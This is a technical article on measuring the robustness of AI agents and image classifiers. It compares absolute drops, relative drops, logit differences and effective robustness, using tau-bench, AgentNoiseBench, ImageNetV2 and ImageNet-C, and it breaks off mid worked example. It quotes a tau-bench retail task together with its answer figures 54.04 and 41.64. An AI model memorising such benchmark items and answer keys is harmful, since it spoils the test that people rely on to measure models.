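# Relative degradation and effective robustness: are robustness gains just accuracy gains?

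## What clean and perturbed scores measure

Relative degradation and effective robustness are two measures of how well an AI system keeps working when conditions get worse. Relative degradation is the share of its ordinary score that a system loses under bad conditions. Effective robustness is how far its score under bad conditions exceeds the score predicted from its ordinary score. The two measures can rank the same pair of systems differently, because a system that was more accurate to begin with usually scores higher under bad conditions too, even without any special resistance to them. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined this problem for image classifiers, programs that label pictures, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which book flights, process refunds and edit code, and which tend to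 do worse when a tool fails or a customer words a request oddly.

### Agents and their tests

A language model takes in text and outputs text. It has no memory between calls, and although it can write a request to look up an order, a separate program, called the scaffold, has to do the lookup. The scaffold gives the model instructions and a list of tools, runs the tool calls the model writes, returns the results, and repeats this until the task ends. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes this loop as the most basic agentic infrastructure. An agent is the model and the scaffold together.

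Usage of "scaffold" and "harness" varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" only for what the model works from, such as its instructions and tool descriptions, and calls the part that runs the loop the "harness". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The looser usage does little harm in testing, because a score measures the model and its scaffold together and may change if the same model is put in a different scaffold.

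An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent completed each one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark built around customer service. Each task has a database of customers and orders, tools that read or change the database, a written policy the agent must follow, and a customer played by a second language model, which works from an instruction the agent never sees. In one task the second model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Store policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts.

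The conversation can take any course, but it counts as a success only if the database shows the return of the water bottle and no other change, and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent's claims about what it did don't count. Anthropic illustrates the general point with an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

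The original benchmark had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and in 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline ones. These scores are now out of date. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools, and the agent must talk the customer through steps such as switching off airplane mode on a simulated phone. In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind the series, released τ³-bench, which added tests of voice agents and of agents that search company documents, and repaired older tasks. Researchers still run the older tasks. For example, *Prefix Executability* (2026) used all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from the τ³-bench release.

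The clean score is the share of tasks an agent completes under the benchmark's ordinary conditions. "Clean" means only that nobody disturbed the run on purpose. The simulated customers still make mistakes. Barres and colleagues measured an error rate of 40% for the retail customer, with 12% critical errors, compared with 16% and 6% in their telecom domain. The answer keys contain mistakes as well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found faults in the other 24. Anthropic also reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy of a flight-booking task and got the customer a better result, which the grader marked as a failure. A clean score therefore reflects some luck and some bad grading as well as skill, and these also affect any comparison with a perturbed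 run.

### Disturbing the run

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a task's conditions that leaves the task solvable. The perturbed score is the share of the same tasks that the agent completes after the change. For a fair comparison, testers change only the conditions and keep the scaffold fixed.

To simulate tool failures, Rabanser and colleagues wrap the agent's tool calls in a program that triggers a fault with probability 0.2. Thirty percent of the faults are timeouts, 25% are server errors, 20% are rate limits, and the rest are network failures or truncated, garbled and empty responses. According to their published pseudocode, the wrapper then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and finally 70% chance of success. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so the model has to deal with a failure in roughly two calls out of a hundred. This mild disturbance may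 partly explain why most models in the study showed little loss.

For a renamed field, the same team changes what the tools return. A flight record that listed "flight_number" and a departure at 14:00:00 now lists "flightNumber" and 2:00 PM. The names of the tools' inputs also change, but the program translates them back before execution, so the database is unchanged. For reworded instructions, the team had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task. In one example, a customer wants an economy seat from New York to Seattle, departing after 11 AM, with three checked bags. The paraphrased customer is chattier and mentions not being a morning person, but the facts are the same, and a competent clerk would book the same ticket.

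Wrong documents are a worse problem. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) give the example of an outdated policy document that leads a customer-service agent to approve a refund the current rules forbid. They perturb four things an agent relies on: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier conversation, and the tool descriptions. Each can have missing, irrelevant or incorrect information, which makes twelve kinds of perturbation.

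A perturbed score is meaningful only if the perturbed tasks can still be solved, because we learn nothing about an agent when it fails an impossible task. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tune the instructions of a noise-writing model so that its edits do as much damage as possible to one strong reference agent while keeping the task solvable. They then freeze those instructions and use them on every agent they test. Xu and colleagues have a separate language model check that each edited task differs from the original in only one component, has the same goal, leaves at least one path to success, and still runs.

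One of their cases shows what "still solvable" means. The task is to calculate the value created when a company priced at 17.1 times its earnings buys another at 4.5 times earnings, where the second company earns $466 million. The right answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million. The perturbation deletes the 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation. The agent could still have found the figure in the slides, where it appears twice, or asked the user for it. It did neither, computed 4.5 × 466 = 2,097, and so reported the purchase price as the gain.

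Checks by a language model are weaker than proof, though. In the τ²-bench telecom tasks, the generator applies the known solution to every task and confirms that it works, but nobody has an equivalent for a rewritten policy document. If a few unsolvable perturbed tasks pass the check, agents that solved the clean versions lose points while agents that failed them lose none, which makes accurate agents look more fragile than they are.

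Perturbations are a form of distribution shift, a difference between the test data and the data a system was trained or first tested on. Taori and colleagues divide such shifts into synthetic ones, which modify existing images by adding blur or fog, for example, and natural ones, which use unmodified images from a different source. Most agent perturbations are synthetic. For images, resistance to synthetic shifts was at most a weak guide to resistance to the natural shifts tested. So a perturbed score measures how an agent copes with the particular disturbances someone chose to inject, and it would be rash to assume it predicts how the agent will handle every other kind.

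### Which of two models is more robust?

Taori and colleagues introduce the difficulty with two imaginary models. Model A has an accuracy of 0.80 on the standard test and 0.75 under a distribution shift. Model B has 0.90 on the standard test and 0.76 under the shift. B is 1 percentage point more accurate than A under the shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points from the standard test, while A's drops by 5.

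Real agents show the same pattern. On a sample of τ²-bench tasks, Wang and colleagues measured clean scores of 0.87 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in its reasoning mode and 0.70 for OpenAI's o3. With noise in the tools, the scores fell to 0.56 and 0.57, which erased Qwen3-Max's 17-point lead.

Taori and colleagues want to call A the more robust model, even though B scores higher in both conditions, because they treat standard accuracy as a confounder. A confounder is a factor that is tied to both of the things being compared, and so can create or hide a connection between them. For example, people who carry lighters get lung cancer more often than people who don't, because smokers are more likely to carry lighters and smoking causes lung cancer. Similarly, a model's high shifted score can come from its general accuracy, so that score alone doesn't show whether the model also has some particular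 resistance to the shift.

The mistake is easy to make when someone tests a new training method. The shifted score goes up and the researcher announces a gain in robustness. Taori and colleagues found that in many such cases the better score on the ordinary test accounted for the improvement. (Where the method itself raises ordinary accuracy, which then raises shifted accuracy, a statistician would call accuracy a mediator and not a confounder. The need to account for it is the same.)

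"More robust" can thus mean at least three things, and different people need different ones.

Someone deploying an agent mostly wants to know which system does best under disturbance. An airline choosing software to handle refunds cares how many refunds are handled correctly, so it should compare perturbed scores together with clean scores, weighted by how often disturbances occur. If a fifth of cases involve a disturbance, Model A succeeds in 79% of cases overall and Model B in about 87%. B does better whatever the mix, so A's smaller drop gives the airline no reason to buy it.

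Which system loses least is a separate question. The size of the loss matters to a benchmark author, who wants to know how far ordinary scores overstate performance and which perturbations do the most harm. Xu and colleagues found that changes to written procedures hurt most on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work, while changes to the user's request hurt most on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks across many software applications. The loss also matters to a deployer who has already planned around the clean score. With B, failures rise from 10 in a hundred to 24, so if the airline hired only enough staff to handle 10, it will have too few.

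A small loss can result from a low clean score, since an agent that solves nothing in the clean run has nothing to lose in the perturbed one. In the APEX-Agents results, Moonshot's Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss of the ten models, going from 40.0 to 39.0. Claude Opus 5 went from 81.0 to 68.2, but its perturbed score was still much higher, so few people would choose Kimi-K3 for that work. Some rankings also depend on whether losses are counted in points or as a share of the clean score, and neither method fully removes the influence of that score.

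To tell whether a training method adds robustness rather than general accuracy, a researcher has to check whether the model scores higher on perturbed data than its clean accuracy predicts. Besides the scores of A and B, this requires knowing how other models with clean accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90 perform under the same perturbation. If models at 0.80 typically fall to 0.70 and models at 0.90 typically fall to 0.80, then A is doing better than expected and B worse.

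The simplest case is a pair of systems with the same clean score, because clean accuracy cannot explain a difference in their perturbed scores. Xu and colleagues report such a pair on APEX-Agents. Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the clean tasks, but they scored 54.1 and 36.4 under perturbation. Both used the same scaffold and tasks, so this looks like a real difference in robustness. However, the benchmark had only 25 tasks and each model attempted each clean task once, so chance could easily produce a tie in the clean scores or a gap in the perturbed ones.

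Rabanser and colleagues argue that two models of equal accuracy can still behave very differently when the input changes slightly. Some people think this needs no separate study, because sufficiently capable models will also be reliable, so we should just make models more capable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this holds in the limit, since a model that never fails is reliable, but they say current models are nowhere near that limit.

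That reply depends on how actual systems behave, and it may hold for only some kinds of system. When one agent holds up better than another under perturbation, how much of the difference is due to its higher clean score, and does any of it remain after accounting for that score?

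## Absolute drops, relative drops and odds

To tell how much of a perturbed score comes from the clean score, we need an assumption about how much a system with no special robustness would lose. Each common measure of a drop has such an assumption built in, though users seldom state it. Below, C is the clean score and P the perturbed score, both as fractions between 0 and 1.

### Three measures and the losses they treat as normal

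The absolute drop is C − P. An agent that goes from 0.80 to 0.60 has an absolute drop of 20 percentage points. Ranking systems by this number makes sense if an ordinary system loses the same number of points whatever its clean score. For example, suppose the disturbance affects only a few easy tasks, which make up a share d of the benchmark. If every system solves those tasks in the clean run, no system solves them in the perturbed run, and nothing else changes, then P = C − d and every system has an absolute drop of d. This can't be true over the whole range of scores, because a system with a clean score below d would have a negative perturbed score.

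The relative drop is (C − P)/C, and the retention ratio is P/C. The two always add up to 1, so they carry the same information. The agent that went from 0.80 to 0.60 has a relative drop of 25% and a retention ratio of 0.75. Under this measure, an ordinary system loses a fixed share of its successes. Suppose that in every system, each success survives the disturbance with probability r and failures remain failures. Then P = r × C + 0 × (1 − C) = rC, so P/C = r and the relative drop is 1 − r for every system.

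The relative drop can be unfair to strong agents, even though it looks neutral. Suppose 2% of tool calls fail and no agent ever recovers from a failed call. An agent that can solve a task with 5 calls then still solves it 90% of the time, and one that can solve a task with 30 calls still solves it 55% of the time. A weak agent that solves only the short tasks keeps 90% of its score. A strong agent that solves the short tasks and an equal number of long ones keeps about 72%, although both agents are equally bad at handling failed calls.

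Rabanser and colleagues cap the retention ratio at 1, using min(P/C, 1). They compute it separately for tool faults, changed data formats and paraphrased instructions, then average the three. The cap keeps the result between 0 and 1, so an agent that does better under the disturbance scores 1. On search tasks run by Wang and colleagues, for example, DeepSeek-V3-0324 went from 0.21 to 0.22 when its tools became noisy, a ratio of 1.05 that the cap would cut to 1. Such gains are often due to chance. Because the cap removes these gains but keeps chance losses, an agent that the disturbance doesn't affect will average slightly below 1. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. Dividing by C achieves that only if ordinary systems lose a fixed share of their successes, and they acknowledge that their normalisation is a subjective choice and one of several possible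 strategies.

The third measure uses odds, the successes divided by the failures, or C/(1 − C). A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at a score of 0.50, positive above that and negative below, and it has no upper or lower limit. The logit difference is logit(C) − logit(P). For the drop from 0.80 to 0.60, it is ln 4 − ln 1.5, or 0.98.

A standard model of exam questions implies that a disturbance shrinks an ordinary system's odds of success by a fixed factor. In this model, a system with ability a succeeds on a task of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), so its odds are e^(a − b) and its logit is a − b. If the disturbance makes every task harder by δ, the logit becomes a − b − δ. The logit difference is then δ for every system, whatever its ability, so the disturbance divides every system's odds by e^δ.

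Strictly, this holds only when all the tasks are equally hard. On a benchmark where half the tasks have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty +2, a disturbance with δ = 1 lowers the score of a system of ability 0 from 0.50 to 0.39, a logit difference of 0.45. It lowers the score of a system of ability 2 from 0.74 to 0.61, a logit difference of 0.60. The logit differences are unequal even though the disturbance made the tasks harder by the same amount for both systems. Real benchmarks also mix easy and hard tasks, so small gaps in logit difference between systems are weak evidence that their robustness differs.

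Using a measure that doesn't match the disturbance can make accuracy look like robustness. Suppose a disturbance divides every system's odds of success by e, about 2.7. Systems with clean scores of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90 will fall to about 0.08, 0.27 and 0.77. Their relative drops are 58%, 46% and 15%. Judged by these percentages alone, the more accurate systems would seem far more robust, even though all three had the same shift in odds. Their absolute drops are 12, 23 and 13 points, which would make the middle system look the most fragile.

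### Four agents with noisy tools

The scores below, from the τ²-bench runs of Wang and colleagues, show how far the measures can disagree on real agents. They add two agents to the earlier pair of Qwen3-Max and o3.

| Agent | Clean score | Score with tool noise | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Retention ratio | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (reasoning mode) | 0.87 | 0.56 | 31 points | 35.6% | 0.64 | 1.66 |
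| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.53 | 0.28 | 25 points | 47.2% | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 13 points | 18.6% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 16 points | 34.0% | 0.66 | 0.68 |

For Qwen3-Max, the relative drop is 0.31/0.87 = 35.6%. Its clean odds are 0.87/0.13 = 6.69, and its odds under noise are 0.56/0.44 = 1.27. The logarithms of these odds, 1.90 and 0.24, differ by 1.66. Noise divided the odds of Qwen3-Max by 5.3 and those of GPT-3.5-turbo by 2.9, from 1.13 to 0.39.

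Which model resisted the noise better depends on the measure. GPT-3.5-turbo did better by absolute drop, losing 25 points while Qwen3-Max lost 31, and it did much better by odds. Qwen3-Max did better by relative drop, losing about a third of its successes while GPT-3.5-turbo lost nearly half.

The disagreement is easier to see if we treat GPT-3.5-turbo as the ordinary system and use it to predict the score under noise of a system with a clean score of 0.87. If every system loses 25 points, the predicted score is 0.62. If every system keeps 52.8% of its successes, it is 0.46. If noise divides every system's odds of success by 2.9, it is 0.70. Qwen3-Max scored 0.56, which is below the first and third predictions and above the second. The predictions differ by as much as 24 points, although all three are based on the same two scores for GPT-3.5-turbo.

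Qwen3-Max is still the better of the two to deploy, since it leads both with and without noise. The disagreement matters only to someone who wants to know whether Qwen3-Max has a particular weakness to bad tools.

### Differences that vanish on another scale

Psychologists who study memory have faced the same problem. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which people recall material after 5 seconds or after 20 seconds. In one condition, recall is better at both times and also falls less between 5 and 20 seconds. Researchers would typically conclude that people in the other condition forget faster.

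Loftus objected that researchers care about the probability of a correct answer only as evidence of something they can't observe, such as the quality of the information a person has stored, and that they rarely know what curve connects the two. Loftus drew four possible curves, all rising. With two of them, people in the second condition did lose quality faster. With the third, both conditions lost quality at the same rate, and with the fourth, the second condition lost it more slowly. Only the simpler findings, that one condition gives better memory and that memory declines with time, held up under all four.

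A difference between two drops is called a removable interaction if applying some increasing function to accuracy makes the drops equal. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with an example from Loftus. On a 100 km trip, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Both changes add 10 km/h but save different amounts of time, even though speed and time measure the same trip.

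The comparison between Qwen3-Max and GPT-3.5-turbo is of this kind. If we raise all their scores to the power 0.63, which preserves their ranking, each agent drops by 0.22. There is no reason to prefer that scale, but it shows that the gap between the two drops depends on how we space the scores, and that someone can prefer another spacing without contradicting the data.

Some differences don't depend on the scale. According to Loftus, when we know only that the curve rises, we can trust an interaction if and only if it is a crossover, where the order of the systems or conditions changes. If system X's clean score is at least as high as system Y's and its perturbed score is at least as low, X's drop is at least as large on every scale. If neither system's range from clean to perturbed score contains the other's, some scale makes the two drops equal.

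Only two of the six pairs among the four agents pass this check. GPT-3.5-turbo's fall from 0.53 to 0.28 includes the whole range of DeepSeek-V3-0324's fall from 0.47 to 0.31, and Qwen3-Max's fall from 0.87 to 0.56 includes the whole range of o3's fall from 0.70 to 0.57. The other four comparisons depend on the choice of scale, including the one between o3 and DeepSeek-V3-0324, even though all the measures in the table agree on it.

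The check can be too strict. If Qwen3-Max had finished at 0.58 instead of 0.56, its comparison with o3 would have failed the check, even though a change that small is well within the noise in these scores. To make the two drops equal, a scale would then have to give the step from 0.57 to 0.58 the same size as the step from 0.70 to 0.87. Such a scale would be hard to defend, so in cases like this it's reasonable to believe that o3 held up better.

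Partial knowledge of the curve can also help. Loftus showed that if success rises ever more slowly as the hidden quantity increases, a larger drop in points from a higher start must also be a larger drop in the hidden quantity. Qwen3-Max's 31-point drop would then be a larger drop in the hidden quantity than GPT-3.5-turbo's 25-point drop. If the curve is S-shaped, we can again trust only crossovers. An S shape seems more plausible for agents, because success on a task tends to start near zero, rise steeply and then level off as ability grows.

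### Floors and ceilings

The most familiar symptoms of this problem are floor and ceiling effects. A score can't go below 0 or above 1, so drops are compressed near the ends. Some tests have a floor above 0. Guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test earns 0.25, so a system that falls from 0.30 to 0.25 has lost all its accuracy above chance, yet its relative drop is only 17%.

Ceilings, by contrast, hide differences in the clean run. Wagenmakers and colleagues use a memory curve in which the chance of recall is 1 − exp(−(x/50)^6), where x is the amount of stored information. Someone who starts with 80 units and loses 20 drops from a score of 1.00 to 0.95, while someone who starts with 60 units and loses 20 drops from 0.95 to 0.23. Their clean scores are almost equal and they lose the same amount of information, but the first person has a reserve that the clean test is too easy to reveal.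 Two agents that both score close to 1.00 on an easy benchmark could differ in the same way.

The logit scale is one attempt to correct for the squeezing. A drop from 0.99 to 0.98 and a drop from 0.50 to 0.49 are both one point, but the first doubles the number of failures and the second hardly changes it. On the logit scale, the drops are 0.70 and 0.04. Whether the first is about seventeen times as bad depends on what the score is used for. A company that fixes each failure by hand pays for one extra failure per hundred tasks in both cases.

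A disturbance can also be too mild, as the tool faults in Rabanser and colleagues' study may have been. When nearly all agents keep nearly all their accuracy, no formula will separate the robust agents from the rest.

Wagenmakers and colleagues argue that floor and ceiling effects are only one sign of a deeper problem, and that conclusions can also conflict in the middle of a scale. The conclusions about Qwen3-Max conflicted in this way. Their survey of citations, textbooks, published articles, students and faculty found that experimental psychologists were mostly unaware of removable interactions 33 years after Loftus's article. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan list binary outcomes and scales with floors and ceilings among the situations in which interactions can appear or disappear depending on the scaling. Agent benchmarks have both features, since each task ends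 in success or failure and the total runs from 0 to 1.

### What medicine does

Medical researchers face the same choice when they compare a treatment's effect in groups with different risks. *Understanding and communicating epidemiological measures of risk and benefit* illustrates it with an imaginary trial of 200 people, in which 12 people fall ill on the treatment and 20 on a placebo. If each group has 100 people, the absolute risk reduction is 8 percentage points and the relative risk reduction is 40%. If the treatment also removes 40% of the risk for people whose risk is only 2%, their risk falls to 1.2%, a reduction of 0.8 points. The relative benefit is the same for both groups, but the absolute benefit is a tenth as large for the low-risk group.

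If a treatment has an effect and the groups differ in their risk without it, conclusions about differences between the groups will depend on the scale (Andersen, 2021, *Absolute vs. relative effects*). Andersen reviewed the last 100 randomised trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that reported subgroup analyses. Of the 28 with a yes-or-no primary outcome, 17 used a relative scale to judge subgroup differences, nine used an absolute scale and one used both. The usual advice is to report both absolute and relative effects. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, for example, recommends this because relative effects tend to be more stable across different baseline risks but can exaggerate the benefit when the outcome is rare.

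Agent researchers who prefer relative drops would still have to choose whether to compare successes or failures. The medical figures are usually ratios of bad outcomes, while a retention ratio is a ratio of good ones, and the two can rank agents differently. Noise multiplied the number of failures by 3.4 for Qwen3-Max, 1.5 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 1.4 for o3 and 1.3 for DeepSeek-V3-0324. By this measure DeepSeek-V3-0324 was the most robust of the four, ahead of o3, which leads on every measure in the table.

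The physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps addressed this asymmetry in 1958, and *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) takes its title from Sheps's paper and supplies causal models for the argument. When an intervention raises the risk, Sheps recommended comparing the shares of people who survive. A harmful exposure can only hurt people who would otherwise have been fine, so it's natural to ask what fraction of them it harms. Most perturbations are harmful exposures, so this advice favours the retention ratio over a ratio of failures. Ratios of failures can also imply impossible failure rates for weak agents. If noise multiplied every agent's failures by 1.4, an agent that already fails 80% of its tasks would fail 112% of them.

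That is a decent argument for the retention ratio, but only if the fraction harmed is the same in the groups being compared. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* shows that the preferred ratio is stable between groups of patients only under certain biological conditions, and nothing guarantees equivalent conditions for agents. The fraction harmed would differ for the strong agent above that also solved tasks with 30 tool calls.

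### The ImageNet-C episode

The choice of measure has shaped a well-known conclusion in computer vision. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by corrupting the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard dataset for image classifiers. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity, and asked that nobody train on the corrupted images.

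Some corruptions do far more harm than others, so they scaled every result by the errors of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. Write E(f, c) for the error rate of a classifier f on corruption c, averaged over the five severities, and E(f, clean) for its error rate on undamaged images. The corruption error is

CE(f, c) = E(f, c) / E(AlexNet, c)

and its average over the 15 corruptions, multiplied by 100, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. This is a measure of how well a classifier does on damaged images, with no allowance for how good it was to begin with. To isolate the damage itself, Hendrycks and Dietterich added a second formula:

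Relative CE(f, c) = [E(f, c) − E(f, clean)] / [E(AlexNet, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

Averaging this over the 15 corruptions gives the relative mCE.

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a much deeper network developed several years later, the clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7. ResNet-50 therefore made far fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but its relative mCE was higher, at 105.0 compared with 100 for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that accuracy explained most of the improvement on corrupted images, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

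Despite its name, the relative mCE is built from absolute drops. It divides the number of accuracy points a classifier loses by the number AlexNet loses. ResNet-50's score of 105.0 therefore means that it lost about 5% more points than AlexNet, which counts against it only if ordinary classifiers all lose the same number of points.

A rough calculation gives the other measures. Let A be AlexNet's average error on corrupted images, in percent. ResNet-50's is then about 0.767A, and its relative mCE of 1.05 means that 0.767A − 23.9 = 1.05 × (A − 43.5). This gives an error of about 77% for AlexNet and 59% for ResNet-50. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats an average of ratios as a ratio of averages. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to about 23%, and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 41%, so AlexNet lost roughly 59% of its correct predictions and ResNet-50 roughly 46%.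 The logit differences are nearly the same, at about 1.5 each. If the benchmark had measured relative drops as (C − P)/C, the paper would have reported a clear gain in robustness.

Some of the paper's other comparisons are more conclusive. DenseNet-121, a network with denser connections between its layers, had a slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7). Two networks that process images at several scales at once had clean errors of 24.6% and mCEs of 73.3 and 73.6. All three were worse than ResNet-50 on clean images but better on average on corrupted ones, and measuring the drop on a different scale cannot change that. So even among the models of 2019, some gains on ImageNet-C were not accuracy gains.

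Some later models have a much lower relative mCE than AlexNet. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) reports a relative mCE of 98.3 for a newer version of ResNet-50, 53.5 for a large transformer called MViTv2-L, and 29.7 for BEiTv2-L, which was first trained on a larger set of images. BEiTv2-L's accuracy fell from 87.4% on clean images to 77.8% on corrupted ones, a drop of about 10 points, compared with about 33 for AlexNet. It also did far better than AlexNet by relative drop and by odds.

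Even this result disappears if we measure robustness by how much corruption multiplies a classifier's errors. BEiTv2-L's clean error of 12.6% is 29% of AlexNet's 43.5%, and its mCE of 28.6 means that its errors on corrupted images are also about 29% of AlexNet's. By this measure, BEiTv2-L is no more robust than AlexNet, despite the decade of work between them. Sheps's argument gives us a reason to reject this measure, but it doesn't settle the choice among the others. That choice depends on how ordinary models with a wide range of clean scores perform under the same disturbance, which we can't learn by comparing only two models.

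## Effective robustness: the score above what clean accuracy predicts

### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) had already collected data of this kind for a different purpose in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same ImageNet test pictures for almost ten years, and Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether this had inflated the scores. They built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They downloaded photographs from Flickr, the source of nearly all the original test pictures, and paid crowd workers to identify the ones that showed the right object. From these they took ten pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, matching new pictures to old ones by how often workers had picked them.

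They then ran classifiers from a decade of research on both sets. All did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 points. Fisher vectors, in the last row below, are a method from before deep neural networks became dominant.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 points | 12.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 points | 14.4% |
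| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 points | 16.6% |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 points | 22.1% |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 points | 31.3% |

The ranking barely changed. ResNet-152 came 21st on both sets, AlexNet came 64th on both, and the original leader, PNASNet, came third. For the neural networks, a simple formula gives the new accuracy, in percent, from the old one:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

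The formula predicts 66.7 for ResNet-152, and its actual score was 67.0. If tuning had inflated the scores, the later models should have dropped the most because they came after the most tuning, but they dropped the least. Recht and colleagues say they can't rule out equal inflation across all models.

AlexNet's relative drop is nearly twice PNASNet's, but this need not mean that PNASNet's design makes it especially robust. The formula predicts PNASNet's new score to within half a point using only its original accuracy. Recht and colleagues also repeated the exercise on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures, and included a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes computed to fool a model. This classifier fell almost exactly on the line that the other models formed.

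*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that much of the drop came from the matching step. Only about ten workers had looked at each picture, so the share who picked it was a noisy estimate of how recognisable it was. The raw Flickr pictures were less recognisable on average than ImageNet's, so a high share for a Flickr picture was more likely to be due to luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping every coin ten times in two piles, one of fair coins and one of coins that always land heads. About one fair coin in a thousand lands heads all ten times and is mistaken for a rigged one.

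Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers look at each picture. The workers picked the original pictures 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After correcting for this difference, the researchers estimate that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remain. The models were still on a straight line, but its slope dropped from 1.13 to 1.01, which is too close to 1 to show that better models lose fewer points.

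So the size of a drop depends heavily on how the test pictures are chosen. Recht and colleagues had seen signs of this when accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points on a version of the new set made from the pictures workers picked most often. The linear trend held through all these changes, and that is enough for comparing models with one another.

### Measuring the distance from the line

Taori and colleagues used this regularity to measure a model's effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy under a shift exceeds the accuracy predicted for an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, most of them synthetic corruptions such as blur and noise at various strengths. Seventy-eight of the classifiers were standard models, trained only on the ordinary ImageNet training set with no particular concern for robustness. These models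 alone determine the baseline trend. Another 86 used some technique meant to add robustness, and most of the rest were trained on far more data.

The procedure for one shift goes like this:

1. Make sure that both test sets cover the same categories. ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes, shares only 113 categories with ImageNet, so the clean accuracy for that comparison comes from those 113 categories.
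2. Measure the clean and shifted accuracy of every reference model, and convert both to logits.
3. Fit a straight line to the reference models: logit(shifted) = a × logit(clean) + b.
4. Take the clean accuracy x of the model under study, find the logit the line gives for it, and convert that back to an accuracy. The result is the expected score, β(x) = 1/(1 + e^−(a × logit(x) + b)).
5. Subtract the expected score from the model's real shifted score.

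In symbols, with acc₁ for clean accuracy and acc₂ for shifted accuracy, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A model on the line has ρ = 0, and a model that beats its expected score by 3 points has ρ = +3.

Each simpler measure amounts to a guess at β. The guess is x − d for the absolute drop, rx for the relative drop, and a logit line with a slope of exactly 1 for the logit difference. Effective robustness instead estimates β from the scores of ordinary models.

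The conversion to logits matters most when the models cover a wide range. The formula above, extended down to Fisher vectors, gives a new accuracy of 18.8%, although the real figure was 24.1%. Recht and colleagues highlight seven neural networks in their main results, and a line fitted to those seven on the logit scale is

logit(new) = 0.92 × logit(original) − 0.48

This comes within half a point of all seven and gives 26.0% for Fisher vectors, which weren't used in the fit. Recht and colleagues also got a better fit over a wide range with the probit, a similar S-shaped conversion. Taori and colleagues chose logits because they gave the straightest lines in practice. A fixed rise in difficulty for every model would produce a roughly straight line on that scale.

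This trend is fitted to only seven models, but it agrees well with the 78-model trend of Taori and colleagues at the top of the range. For a clean accuracy of 88.3%, it predicts 79.9% on ImageNetV2, and theirs predicts 79.7%.

### A worked example, and why one number isn't enough

Suppose a classifier f has a clean accuracy of 76.0% and a shifted accuracy of 64.1%, exactly what the seven-model line predicts. We retrain it with a new technique and get f₁, which has a clean accuracy of 70.0% and a shifted accuracy of 61.0%.

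The clean odds of f₁ are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, and their logarithm is 0.847. The line gives 0.92 × 0.847 − 0.48 = 0.299. Converting this back to a probability gives 1/(1 + e^−0.299) = 0.574, so the expected score is 57.4%. The actual score is 61.0%, so ρ(f₁) = +3.6 points.

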